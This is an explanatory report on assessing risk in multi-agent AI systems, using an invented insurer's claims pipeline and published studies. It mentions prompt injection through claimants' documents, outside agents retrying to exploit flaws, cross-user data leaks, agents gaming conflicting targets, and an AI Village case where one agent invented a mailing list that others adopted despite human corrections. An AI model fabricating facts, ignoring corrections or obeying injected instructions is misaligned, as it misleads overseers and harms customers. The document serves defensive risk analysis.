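# Risk assessment of multi-agent AI systems: when and where to assess, and who is accountable

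## What is a multi-agent AI system, and what does assessing its risk involve?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that can affect each other's information or actions. Each agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools such as a database or a payment service, observe the result and repeat. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some have begun to let agents pass work to one another. To assess the risk of such a system, an organisation works out how the system could fail, how likely and harmful each failure would be, and which safeguards to add. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then decides whether to do so.

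### From one agent to several

Definitions of an agent vary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent if it plans, acts and observes in a loop. By this definition, a program that sends a model one prompt and prints the answer is not an agent. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a customer's insurance policy covers a burst pipe. The agent plans to look up the policy, queries the database, finds two customers with the same name, and changes its plan to ask for an address. The model plans, and the surrounding software turns the model's output into database queries and feeds the results back. The software can also pause the loop until a person approves the next step.

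How much harm an agent can do depends partly on its action-space and its autonomy, which are easily confused. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes the two. The action-space is the set of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, without instructions or approval for each step. An agent that follows a fixed procedure but can delete a customer database has little autonomy and a dangerous action-space. If an agent can choose how to investigate a fault but can only read files, it has a lot of autonomy and a less dangerous action-space.

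Agents form one system if one can influence another, and agents with no link between them do not. The link may be a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit, so two agents that never message each other can still belong to the same system if they share a calendar. Copies of a single design count as separate agents because each works from its own context. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work or information to another.

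IMDA describes three common arrangements:

- **Sequential:** agents work one after another, and each takes the previous agent's output as its input.
- **Supervisor:** one agent coordinates several specialists and calls on them when it needs them.
- **Swarm:** agents work at the same time and hand work to one another as required.

A task with well-defined steps suits the sequential arrangement, and open-ended research may suit a swarm, though many systems mix the patterns. The arrangement affects how much there is to assess. Four agents in a line have three handoffs, while a supervisor with three specialists has six, counting the replies. A swarm of four agents has twelve if any agent can pass work to any other. With ten agents, a line has nine handoffs and such a swarm has ninety. IMDA points out that splitting work among agents also has a safety benefit, because an organisation can give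 each agent only the tools and permissions that its own task needs.

### What organisations were running in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two main kinds of deployment. Inside organisations, agents helped staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a test could check the output. Agents that dealt with customers had strict limits and narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents.

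Deliberately connected agents were still rare outside coding, where one agent commonly starts several others to work on parts of a problem in parallel. Some customer-facing systems had a routing agent that sent each query to a specialist agent. Often only one agent was active at a time and the specialist received the whole original query, which left little room for misunderstanding. AI assistants used by staff could also interact by accident through a shared document or codebase.

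IMDA remarks that organisations commonly set up several agents to work together, whereas Reid and colleagues had yet to see organisations deliberately link different agents across several business functions. These accounts are in slight tension but probably compatible, since IMDA's examples include a system at PwC Singapore in which three agents share one narrow task, drafting sections of internal reports. However, Reid and colleagues base their account on conversations with a selection of firms and give no count.

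Surveys provide a different count, the share of firms that have deployed agents. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey that the bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator. Of the responding firms, 80% had deployed agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that relays the Financial Times. The answers were self-reported and came from about 100 firms. The results came out after the Gradient report but describe much the same period, because the survey closed on 31 July, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

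Finance is also well ahead of the wider economy. The UK's national statistics office, the ONS, found that only 18% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used large language models in June 2026. Larger organisations are also more likely to be scaling up agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were doing so, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

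None of these figures shows how many firms connect their agents, and the nearest evidence is older. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. About 8% of the systems mainly served other software, a category that includes other agents; the rest served people. In 68% of the systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own networks and events, so the percentages are rough, but they fit what Gradient heard the following year. Many organisations had agents by mid-2026, but far fewer seem to have built systems in which agents depend on one another.

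### The worked example: an insurer's claims system

An invented insurer will serve as the running example. It handles 1,000 claims a day with four agents in a sequential arrangement.

| Agent | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the claim form and supporting documents | A record of the claim |
| Triage | Sorts the claim by type and urgency | The record, with a category |
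| Assessment | Checks the claim against the policy and sets an amount | The amount and the reasons for it |
| Payment | Pays claims up to $2,000 by itself | Any larger claim, to a person for approval |

Together the agents take about 10,000 actions a day, or ten for each claim. That averages one action roughly every nine seconds. If every claim were at the limit, the insurer could pay out $2 million in a day without a person approving any of it.

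The insurer is the system's deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. It is also the agents' principal, the party on whose behalf and under whose authority they act. This is the simplest case to govern because no other organisation's agents take part.

Such a system would put the insurer ahead of most real ones. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the European Union's insurance supervisor, received responses from 347 insurers. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, but most were still trying to prove that it could work. The design is realistic, though. Reid and colleagues mention Nemo, a system at the insurer Allianz that assesses, verifies and resolves simple claims. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues had built an agent to help clinicians obtain insurance approval. It checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks, always in that order. Its builders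 learn about mistakes slowly, through financial losses or delays for patients, and a claims insurer could expect the same difficulty.

### How a risk becomes a harm

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Multiplying the two into one number can hide differences between risks that need different safeguards. Suppose the insurer's assessment agent overvalues five claims a day by $400 each, which costs $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. Now suppose instead that the agent works perfectly except on one day a year, when a fault inflates all 1,000 claims by $730 each. The annual loss is the same, but spot checks would help with the small daily errors, while the single bad day would require a way to stop payments quickly.

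According to IMDA, the severity of a risk grows when an agent can reach sensitive data, change records instead of only reading them, or take actions that are hard to undo. Likelihood grows with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, and exposure to outside material. The insurer's payment agent has a simple job, but its errors could be more severe because it moves money that may be hard to get back. Problems are more likely to start with the intake agent, which cannot pay anyone but reads documents from strangers. Those documents may contain hidden instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Because the agents work in sequence, a problem that starts with the intake agent can reach the payment agent, where the harm would be more severe.

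Reid and colleagues trace that path with a causal chain. It begins with a risk factor, a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. For example, the triage agent might describe each claim to the assessment agent in a free-form paragraph. The insurer might run the system this way for months without a failure. Then one paragraph leaves out the date of the incident, and the assessment agent assumes that the damage happened on the day of the claim. This is a failure mode, a specific way the system can go wrong. If the policy began after the incident but before the claim, the resulting harm is that the insurer pays for damage it never covered.

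Controls act at different points along the chain. A prevention control is meant to stop a risk factor from causing a failure. The insurer could replace the paragraph with a form that has fixed fields for details such as the policy number, incident date and amount, and block the handoff whenever a field is empty. A recovery control detects a failure already under way and limits the harm. For example, the insurer could briefly delay payment to check the incident date against the policy. Both kinds depend on foundational controls, such as logs and a separate identity for each agent. Without these, staff could not find out where the wrong date came from. Assurance activities test whether the controls work. Staff might submit claims with missing dates and count how many get through.

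Risk factors, failure modes and controls rarely match one to one. A single risk factor can lead to several failure modes, and one control may help with many of them, so fixed forms could be worthwhile even if missing dates are uncommon. The forms would still miss some errors, such as a wrong date entered in the right field. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is called residual risk. IMDA is clear that there will always be some, and the insurer has to decide whether it can tolerate the amount left.

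### Who does the work and who answers for it

The differences between responsibility, accountability and liability matter when something goes wrong, although the words are often used as synonyms. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, and a person or organisation that delegates the task remains accountable. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

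Suppose the insurer's testers never tried a claim with a missing date. They were responsible for testing, but the head of claims, who put the system into use, is accountable for the overpayments and cannot transfer that accountability to them. If the same fault had led the system to reject valid claims, the insurer might also be liable to its policyholders, regardless of who was accountable within the company.

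Giving a task to an agent does not transfer accountability for the result. Reid and colleagues observe that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it accountable as an employer can with an employee. IMDA therefore holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

### The conventional assessment

Most organisations already have a procedure for approving new systems. Staff list the activities the system will perform, assess the risk of each, and choose controls. An owner reviews the residual risk and signs off before the system goes live.

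The procedure can work well for an agent with a short list of jobs. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, used a version of it before an agent took over its internal IT requests. Staff scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handled password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer's involvement. For another 30%, the agent could diagnose the problem and propose a fix, but an engineer had to approve it. The agent was not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes. Dayos has continued its assessment since launch by having a reviewer audit a sample of the automated cases every two weeks.

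Agents with broader tasks are harder to assess because they choose their own steps, so nobody can list in advance everything they might do. Connecting agents adds failures that arise from their interactions, which an assessor can miss by examining each agent separately.

An organisation such as the insurer has to decide when to assess the system, and whether to assess single agents, the handoffs between them or the whole system. It also has to work out who is accountable when several agents, several teams and perhaps a supplier may all have contributed to one bad payment. Finally, it has to train people to notice that payments are going wrong, and to know how to stop them, while the system is still taking an action every nine seconds.

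## Why can safe agents add up to an unsafe system?

Suppose the insurer tests its four agents one at a time and all of them pass. The intake agent copies claim forms accurately, and the payment agent pays exactly the amount it receives. The system can still pay the wrong amount, because the payment agent will follow a wrong instruction as exactly as a right one. Only a test of the agents working together could reveal this. More generally, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They consider only organisations that control every agent in the system, as the insurer does, so the warning applies even without hostile outsiders or rival companies.

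### How many failures come from interaction?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. A trace is the recorded sequence of a system's messages, decisions and actions. The researchers closely read 150 traces to develop a list of 14 types of failure. Of the failures they found, 44.2% were faults in the system's design, such as unclear instructions or roles; 32.3% were breakdowns between agents; and 23.5% were missing or poor checks on the result.

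About one failure in three was therefore miscoordination, but this includes cases where an agent's action did not match its own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Those cases account for 13.2 of the 32.3 percentage points, and without them the share is 19.1%, or about one in five. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4 era, and newer models probably fail less often. The percentages are shares of the failures, so the insurer cannot use them to estimate how many of its claims will go wrong.

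### Misread handoffs

Suppose a customer's policy began on 15 March and a pipe burst on 3 April. The intake agent records the date of the damage as 03/04. The assessment agent reads this as 4 March, finds that the policy had not yet begun, and rejects a valid claim. Each agent would pass its own test, since the first recorded the right date and the second applied the policy correctly to the date it read. The failure is possible because the date can be read two ways, and the assessment agent cannot see the original form or ask which date is meant.

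The fixed-field form from the previous section is a structured handoff, and it can prevent this misreading if it also sets a format for each field. The insurer could require the year first in every date and a currency with every amount. A link from each value to its source document would let the assessment agent catch errors that a fixed format doesn't prevent.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested structured handoffs on multiple-choice questions. In each pipeline, a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. In the simple version, each agent passed on only the question and a one-letter answer. The structured version gave the agents clear roles, checked each output and passed it on in a consistent format.

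On 127 programming questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.2% alone. Barrak then made it the planner and gave the later roles to two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Adding these two agents in a simple pipeline lowered the score to 71.7%, and structured handoffs brought it back to 99.2%. The effect was much smaller on 283 logic questions, where Gemini alone scored 84.5% and structured handoffs raised the pipeline's score from 81.3% to 83.8%.

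Barrak's other results suggest that the simple version went wrong because the last agent discarded the earlier work and answered the question afresh. It had received only a single letter, with no reasoning to check. On the programming questions, every simple pipeline that ended with Gemini scored 99.2%, while those that ended with GPT-4o scored between 71% and 74%, close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o scored alone.

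Some of the larger gains in the experiment probably had little to do with handoffs. The accuracy of a pipeline of three copies of GPT-4o rose from 73.2% to 89.0% with the structured version, but GPT-4o's answers as planner were already 89.0% correct before any handoff. The new set-up had evidently improved the first agent's work. The better evidence for structured handoffs is the pipeline in which Gemini's correct answers stayed correct after passing through two weaker models. Structure also raised costs two- to threefold, and the typical wait grew from about 2 seconds in the lightest set-ups to 20–25 seconds in the heaviest.

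### Cascading errors

An error cascades when later agents treat an earlier agent's output as settled and build on it. Dividing a job among agents does not by itself protect against this, because each agent does a different part. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), a paper on error in trees of agents, contrasts this with circuits that contain redundant copies of a component, where the other copies can outvote one that fails. The insurer's other three agents cannot outvote a faulty triage agent, because none of them does triage.

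Suppose each of the four agents is right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a claim comes out right only when all four agents get it right:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.922

So the system gets 92.2% of claims right, and about 78 of the 1,000 daily claims go wrong. For the system to get 98% of claims right, each agent would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

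The independence assumption matters less here than one might expect. If the agents never erred on the same claim, 80 claims a day would go wrong, almost the same as before. If all four always erred on the same difficult claims, only 20 would. Overlapping errors therefore reduce failures in a chain of agents, but increase them when agents vote.

Real agents may also correct or worsen one another's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

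| Arrangement | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart, and nobody compares their outputs | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate in rounds | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and reviews work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

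The 17.2 figure estimates the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not a seventeenfold increase in wrong answers. The researchers estimate that failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. In the table's averages, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, while the other arrangements did about as well as the single agent. The amplification figure also did not help predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

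The experiment supports the modest conclusion that combining unchecked outputs is worse than having someone review them. It did not include a simple sequence like the insurer's, and its strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. In a 2026 revision, the team tested its predictions on newer models with one of the six task sets, web research. The predicted success rates of multi-agent systems were off by about six percentage points on average. This is encouraging, but the same team did the check and used only one kind of task.

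In a forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents in a sequence never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the pipeline gave a confident probability as its forecast. The insurer could guard against this kind of failure by checking a claim against evidence from outside the chain before paying it. For instance, ordinary software could look up the policy's start date in the insurer's database instead of relying on the date that three agents have passed along.

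### False consensus

Agents that discuss a question can talk one another out of the right answer. In another case from the same forecasting experiment, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In a third case, the agents settled around a midpoint between their estimates. These cases show that false consensus happens, but not how often.

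Agents can conform to one another when they see the others' answers before committing to their own and the procedure treats agreement as the goal. Suppose an insurer asks three agents whether a policy covers some water damage. Two say yes. The third notices signs of a slow leak, which the policy excludes, but drops the objection after reading the other two answers. The file then shows three agents in agreement, which looks more reassuring than the original split.

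Collecting the answers separately, before any discussion, would preserve the objection. The insurer could then send split decisions to a person, if that person has time to review them properly.

### Shared errors

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer without communicating. If they run on the same model, or on models with similar training, one misleading document may fool them all. This weakens the natural safeguard of asking several agents and taking a vote.

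Suppose three agents each get the coverage question wrong on 10% of claims, and the insurer follows the majority. If the errors are independent, exactly two agents are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of claims, and all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of claims, compared with 10% for a single agent.

Now suppose that a confusing clause makes all three agents fail together on 6% of claims. Each agent's overall error rate is still 10%, so each errs independently on about 4.3% of the remaining claims. A majority errs on another 0.5% of all claims, which brings the vote's error rate to 6.5%. If the agents always err together, the vote is wrong on 10% of claims, and the insurer has paid for three agents to get the accuracy of one. With 1,000 claims a day, independent, partly shared and fully shared errors lead to 28, 65 and 100 wrong decisions, respectively.

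*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models in all and found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

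Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, newer models will make fewer mistakes but share more of them. In the same study, a model used as a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An insurer's checking agent could miss errors for the same reason.

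The 60% is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It cannot be used directly in the voting calculation, which depends on how often both are wrong at once, but the two are related in practice. When a question has many possible answers, two agents that make different mistakes will disagree, which alerts the insurer to a problem, whereas two that make the same mistake form a majority for the wrong answer.

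Some of the agreement may also reflect faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did so on six others. The models apparently agreed because the test was flawed. Such flaws probably explain only a small part of the agreement, since it extends over thousands of questions.

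Using models from several companies should therefore make a vote somewhat more reliable, but it cannot make the errors independent. A check that works differently would be better, such as a program that compares the claimed amount with the policy limit or a phone call to the plumber who wrote the invoice, because it would not share a language model's misreadings.

### Drift of shared beliefs

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies pursue long projects together. Each agent has its own computer and memory, and they share a group chat. In 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. According to *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the project, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. In response, Sonnet created an empty file with "93" in its name.

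All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. The agents gave up on the list, and 23 people came to the event anyway.

The four agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mixing models did not prevent the failure because one agent made the mistake and the others copied it. AI Digest observes that the other agents tended to take such statements at face value and write them into their memories. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reports a similar occasion, when the agents remembered sign-up responses that had supposedly gone missing. An operator told them that one agent had probably invented the responses and the rest had recorded them.

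False information can also build up gradually. Agents that work for weeks cannot keep track of every detail, so they summarise their notes and later summarise the summaries. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often catch a mistake within a session by checking its log of actions, but after enough summaries only the conclusion remains, and the next agent treats it as fact. By then, its source may also be hard to trace.

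The insurer would be vulnerable to this if its agents kept a shared file of notes about customers. The triage agent might write "possible duplicate claim", a later summary might shorten this to "duplicate claims", and the assessment agent might then start to reject that customer's claims. To prevent this, the insurer could require every note to carry its date, its author and a link to the original evidence, and could delete notes that nobody has confirmed within a set period. Staff also need a way to correct the stored note itself, because the agents in the AI Village went on searching after people corrected them in conversation.

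### Leaks between users' contexts

Agents that serve many people can carry one person's information into another's case. Suppose the assessment agent keeps notes on past claims to treat similar ones consistently. Its explanation of one customer's settlement might then include a medical detail from somebody else's claim. This can happen without an attack on the system, and the notes would be harmless if the agent had only one customer.

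The other route is a request passed between agents with different permissions. Imagine that the insurer adds an agent to answer customers' questions and lets it consult the assessment agent, which can read every claim. A customer asks about "the claim at 12 Hill Street", where a neighbour in another flat has also claimed. The customer-service agent can't read the neighbour's file, but it can ask the assessment agent, which can. If the request arrives without the customer's identity, the assessment agent can't reliably tell that it should refuse.

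Both kinds of leak require a memory or a permission that spans several users, so the insurer can give each claim a separate memory, attach the customer's identity to every request, and have the database refuse any record that the customer is not allowed to see. Telling the agents to keep information confidential is a weaker control, because a model can misread or ignore an instruction. It is hard to estimate from experiments how common such leaks are, because the usual benchmark task has no second customer whose data an agent could reveal.

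### Conflicting goals

Agents with one owner can still work against each other if their instructions conflict. Each agent does what is reasonable for its own objective, but the combined result is worse for the organisation. Reid and colleagues list this among the main ways a single organisation's multi-agent system can fail.

Suppose the insurer tells the triage agent to keep waiting times short and the assessment agent to keep complaints low. The triage agent labels doubtful claims as simple, because simple claims are processed faster. The assessment agent checks simple claims less closely and approves most of them, because customers rarely complain about approvals. Both agents meet their targets, but the insurer overpays.

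The insurer could reduce the problem by judging both agents on a shared result, such as the proportion of claims paid correctly, and by stating which goal takes priority when two conflict. It would also need limits that no target can override. For example, a claim with a missing document should never count as simple, however long the queue is.

Conflict is harder to remove when the agents act for different principals. If a repair company's agent negotiates a price with an insurer's agent, the insurer cannot simply rewrite the repair company's instructions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compared failures in such settings with the list by Cemri and colleagues, which came from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. Some of the failures had no counterpart on that list, because they arise only when agents have separate principals or private information.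 An action can also serve one principal loyally and be a failure from the other's point of view.

### When more agents make a system more reliable

Adding agents can also reduce errors, since one agent may catch another's mistakes. When Cemri and colleagues gave one system an extra step to check its result against the original task, its success rate on programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that agents that reviewed one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The gain was largest in financial analysis, where the outputs were structured numbers, which are easier to check. However, fewer factual errors did not mean more completed tasks overall, as the success rates in the table show.

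A checking agent helps only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose the insurer adds one after its four agents, which together get 92.2% of claims right. If the checker corrects half of the wrong claims and spoils 1% of the right ones, about 48 claims a day go wrong instead of 78. If it spoils 5% of the right ones, the number rises to 85, and the insurer would be better off without it. The checker receives nearly twelve right claims for every wrong one, so even a small error rate on the right ones can cancel its benefit.

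Barrak measured how often models repaired wrong answers and how often they spoiled right ones. As a critic, GPT-4o repaired a wrong answer in 5.2% of cases and spoiled a right one in 0.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 3.0% and spoiled 1.9% in the same role, so the answers it spoiled offset most of those it repaired. As an executor, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 10.0% and spoiled only 0.25%. An organisation therefore needs to test a model in the role it will have.

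How well a team of agents performs also depends on the structure of the task. In the experiment by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a centralised team completed 63.1% of the financial tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. Different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time, and a coordinator combined their findings. On the planning tasks, where each step depended on the one before, a single agent completed 56.8%, while every multi-agent arrangement completed between 17.0% and 34.6%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and finished the item in three steps, while a team used one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to do the work.

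*ToMAS* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes from results like these that the simpler system generally performs better when both have the same budget. The insurer's work is mostly sequential, so the insurer should not expect four agents to be more accurate than one good agent. It may still have a sound reason to separate them, because an intake agent that reads documents from strangers should not also be able to send money.

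Many failures are also ordinary mistakes by one agent, which a better agent would prevent. The search for the 93 contacts began with a single fabrication by o3. If the insurer raised each of its four agents from 98% to 99% accuracy, wrong claims would fall from 78 a day to about 39, fewer than with the useful checker above. But that improvement would not help the customer whose pipe burst on 3 April. Both agents handling that claim had already passed their tests, and it went wrong because they read the same date differently.

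## Where should the assessment be aimed?

A test of the handoff would have revealed the misread burst-pipe date, so the insurer has to decide what to assess before deciding how. It could assess anything from the language model alone to a network of several firms' agents.

### From the model to other firms' agents

Each possible object of assessment leaves some failures out of view.

| Object of assessment | What an assessor can find | What an assessor can miss |
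|---|---|---|
| The language model | Weaknesses shared by every agent that runs on it, such as a tendency to obey hidden instructions | What the model does once it has tools and permissions |
| A single agent | Wrong use of tools, excessive permissions, errors in its own task | A correct output that the next agent misreads |
| The whole workflow | Bad handoffs, cascading errors, conflicting goals | Other workflows that draw on the same data, budget or model |
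| All the organisation's agents | Forgotten agents, accidental links, dependence on one model | How a particular task goes wrong |
| The system including other firms' agents | Misunderstandings and conflicts between firms | Whatever the other firms do not disclose |

Tests of a model are easy to reuse, because the results apply to every agent that runs on it, but they show less about how an agent will behave than tests of the agent itself. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a risk framework for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It cites earlier studies in which agents were more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they run on.

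Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity make a related criticism in a risk-management profile for agentic AI, which extends a general AI framework from the US standards agency NIST. They find that many existing frameworks centre on the model and may not properly account for an agent's tools, surroundings or communication with other agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a trade-press account of the profile.

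Reid and colleagues go further and argue that the assessment must target the system of interacting agents. For the insurer, the sensible main target is therefore the whole claims workflow. Tests of the model and of single agents are still useful evidence, since a weak intake agent will spoil any workflow.

However, a workflow can also fail because of something outside it. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent uses the service freely, the allowance runs out early, and all the agents' work stalls, even for those that made few calls. If the insurer's marketing agents shared an allowance with its claims agents, a large marketing campaign could stop claims for the day. An assessor who looked only at the claims workflow would miss this risk.

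At the other extreme, *Governance by Design* (2026), a paper on societies of agents that span the internet, criticises the Berkeley profile for taking the single organisation as its unit of analysis, and Singapore's framework for being unable to govern agents that cross jurisdictions. Both criticisms are fair for societies of that scale, but they matter less to an insurer deciding where to begin, because it cannot inspect the inner workings of another firm's agent and may not yet have a complete list of its own agents.

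### The inventory comes first

Organisations can lose track of their agents. IMDA describes "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management and old ones may not work properly with new ones. Reid and colleagues add that suppliers now build agents into everyday office software, so staff with no technical background may have one without asking for it. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed existing standards and found minimal discussion of how to govern a fleet of agents.

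IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity, issued from a central system that also records its permissions. Each identity should be traceable to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Khoo and colleagues suggest a standard form on which developers declare what their system can do, which risks apply and which controls they have adopted, with a central team to check the answers. But the forms depend on people filling them in, and an agent that borrows an employee's login will not appear in the identity system. An organisation could find some of the agents these methods miss by comparing the identity records and the forms with its software bills.

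To draw a boundary, the insurer needs an inventory that records, besides each agent's name and owner, what it reads, what it can change, which model it runs on and who outside the organisation can reach it. With 40 agents there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 possible pairs, too many to investigate one by one, but most will have no file, message or database in common. The insurer can use the inventory to pick out the few that do.

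Suppose the fraud team has an AI research assistant that writes notes in customers' files. The claims system's assessment agent reads those files, so the system has five agents rather than the four in its design documents.

To find the boundary, the insurer can start from the harm it most wants to prevent, a wrong payment, and work back to every agent whose output could affect a payment. It can also work forwards using taint tracing, which IMDA recommends, where an assessor maps the workflows and follows untrusted data through them. If a stranger's invoice can influence the payment agent, every agent along that path belongs inside the boundary.

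Including more agents in the assessment takes more testing. Reid and colleagues point out that the possible states of a system multiply as agents join it, and that testers have to repeat each trial because the same starting point can lead to different results. The agent that books meeting rooms can therefore stay outside the boundary unless the inventory shows a route from it to a payment.

### Singular, federated and open governance

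Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three governance tiers. The tier depends on the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, agents from several organisations interact under rules that all the organisations have accepted. Each organisation controls only its own agents and relies on a contract or a shared platform for protection from the rest. An open environment has no central authority. An organisation there has to distrust unfamiliar agents by default and verify whatever it needs to know.

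Company boundaries are only a rough guide to the tier. Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to mean any unit with its own governing authority, so two divisions of one company that set their own rules may form a federated system. They also treat a supplier and its customer as jointly deploying one agent, so renting an agent does not by itself end singular governance. The insurer could rent its intake agent and stay in the singular tier, but it would leave that tier if a repair company's own agent began to negotiate prices with the assessment agent.

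To classify a system, an assessor can check who controls the agent at the other end of each link and, if it is another party, whether that party has accepted rules that the insurer can enforce. The insurer's internal handoffs are all singular. A link to a repair company's agent under a standing contract is federated, and a link to an unknown claimant's agent through a public web form is open.

The whole system takes the tier of its weakest link, so one unknown agent makes it open. The assessment should also record the tier of each link, to show which links the insurer can change itself and where it depends on others. For example, the insurer can rewrite the handoff between its triage and assessment agents at any time, no matter who fills in the web form.

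### How a system changes tier unnoticed

Suppose an insurer designed its claims system for people who fill in forms, and a customer now asks an AI browser, an agent that operates websites on a person's behalf, to file a claim. The form looks like any other, and the insurer has changed nothing. Reid and colleagues warn that the system nevertheless now includes an agent the insurer does not control, and can fail in ways that would be ruled out if a single organization governed every agent.

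They also write that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions. The two statements are compatible if leaving a public web form open to agents counts as a decision. That seems reasonable, but an organisation could easily make that decision without noticing.

The tier of a customer's agent depends on the customer. Reid and colleagues place claims systems such as Allianz's Nemo in the federated tier because trusted customers have agreed to the company's terms of use. Customers who have not proved their identity belong in the open tier, as do those who have logged in but cannot be relied on to follow the terms.

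Some uses of AI by customers do not change the assessment. A chatbot that tidies up a customer's description of a burst pipe is not an agent by the definition used here, because it does not act and observe the result. An AI browser that submits a claim, reads the refusal, rewrites the claim and tries again is an agent, and it can learn from the replies. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of strategy, in which one agent finds and exploits a flaw in another.

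Repeated attempts can greatly increase the insurer's exposure even if its own agents work as well as before. Suppose a person who submits a false claim once has a 5% chance of getting it through. If an agent makes 20 independent attempts with the same chance each time, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Suppliers can change the tier too. For example, a plumber might start using an agent to write invoices and answer the assessment agent's questions about them. The fixed-field form that helped inside the company is less reliable here, because the two firms may give a field different meanings. Under "completion date", the plumber's agent might enter the day it sent the invoice, while the assessment agent reads it as the day the repair ended. The form would accept the date, and nothing would alert either agent to the mismatch.

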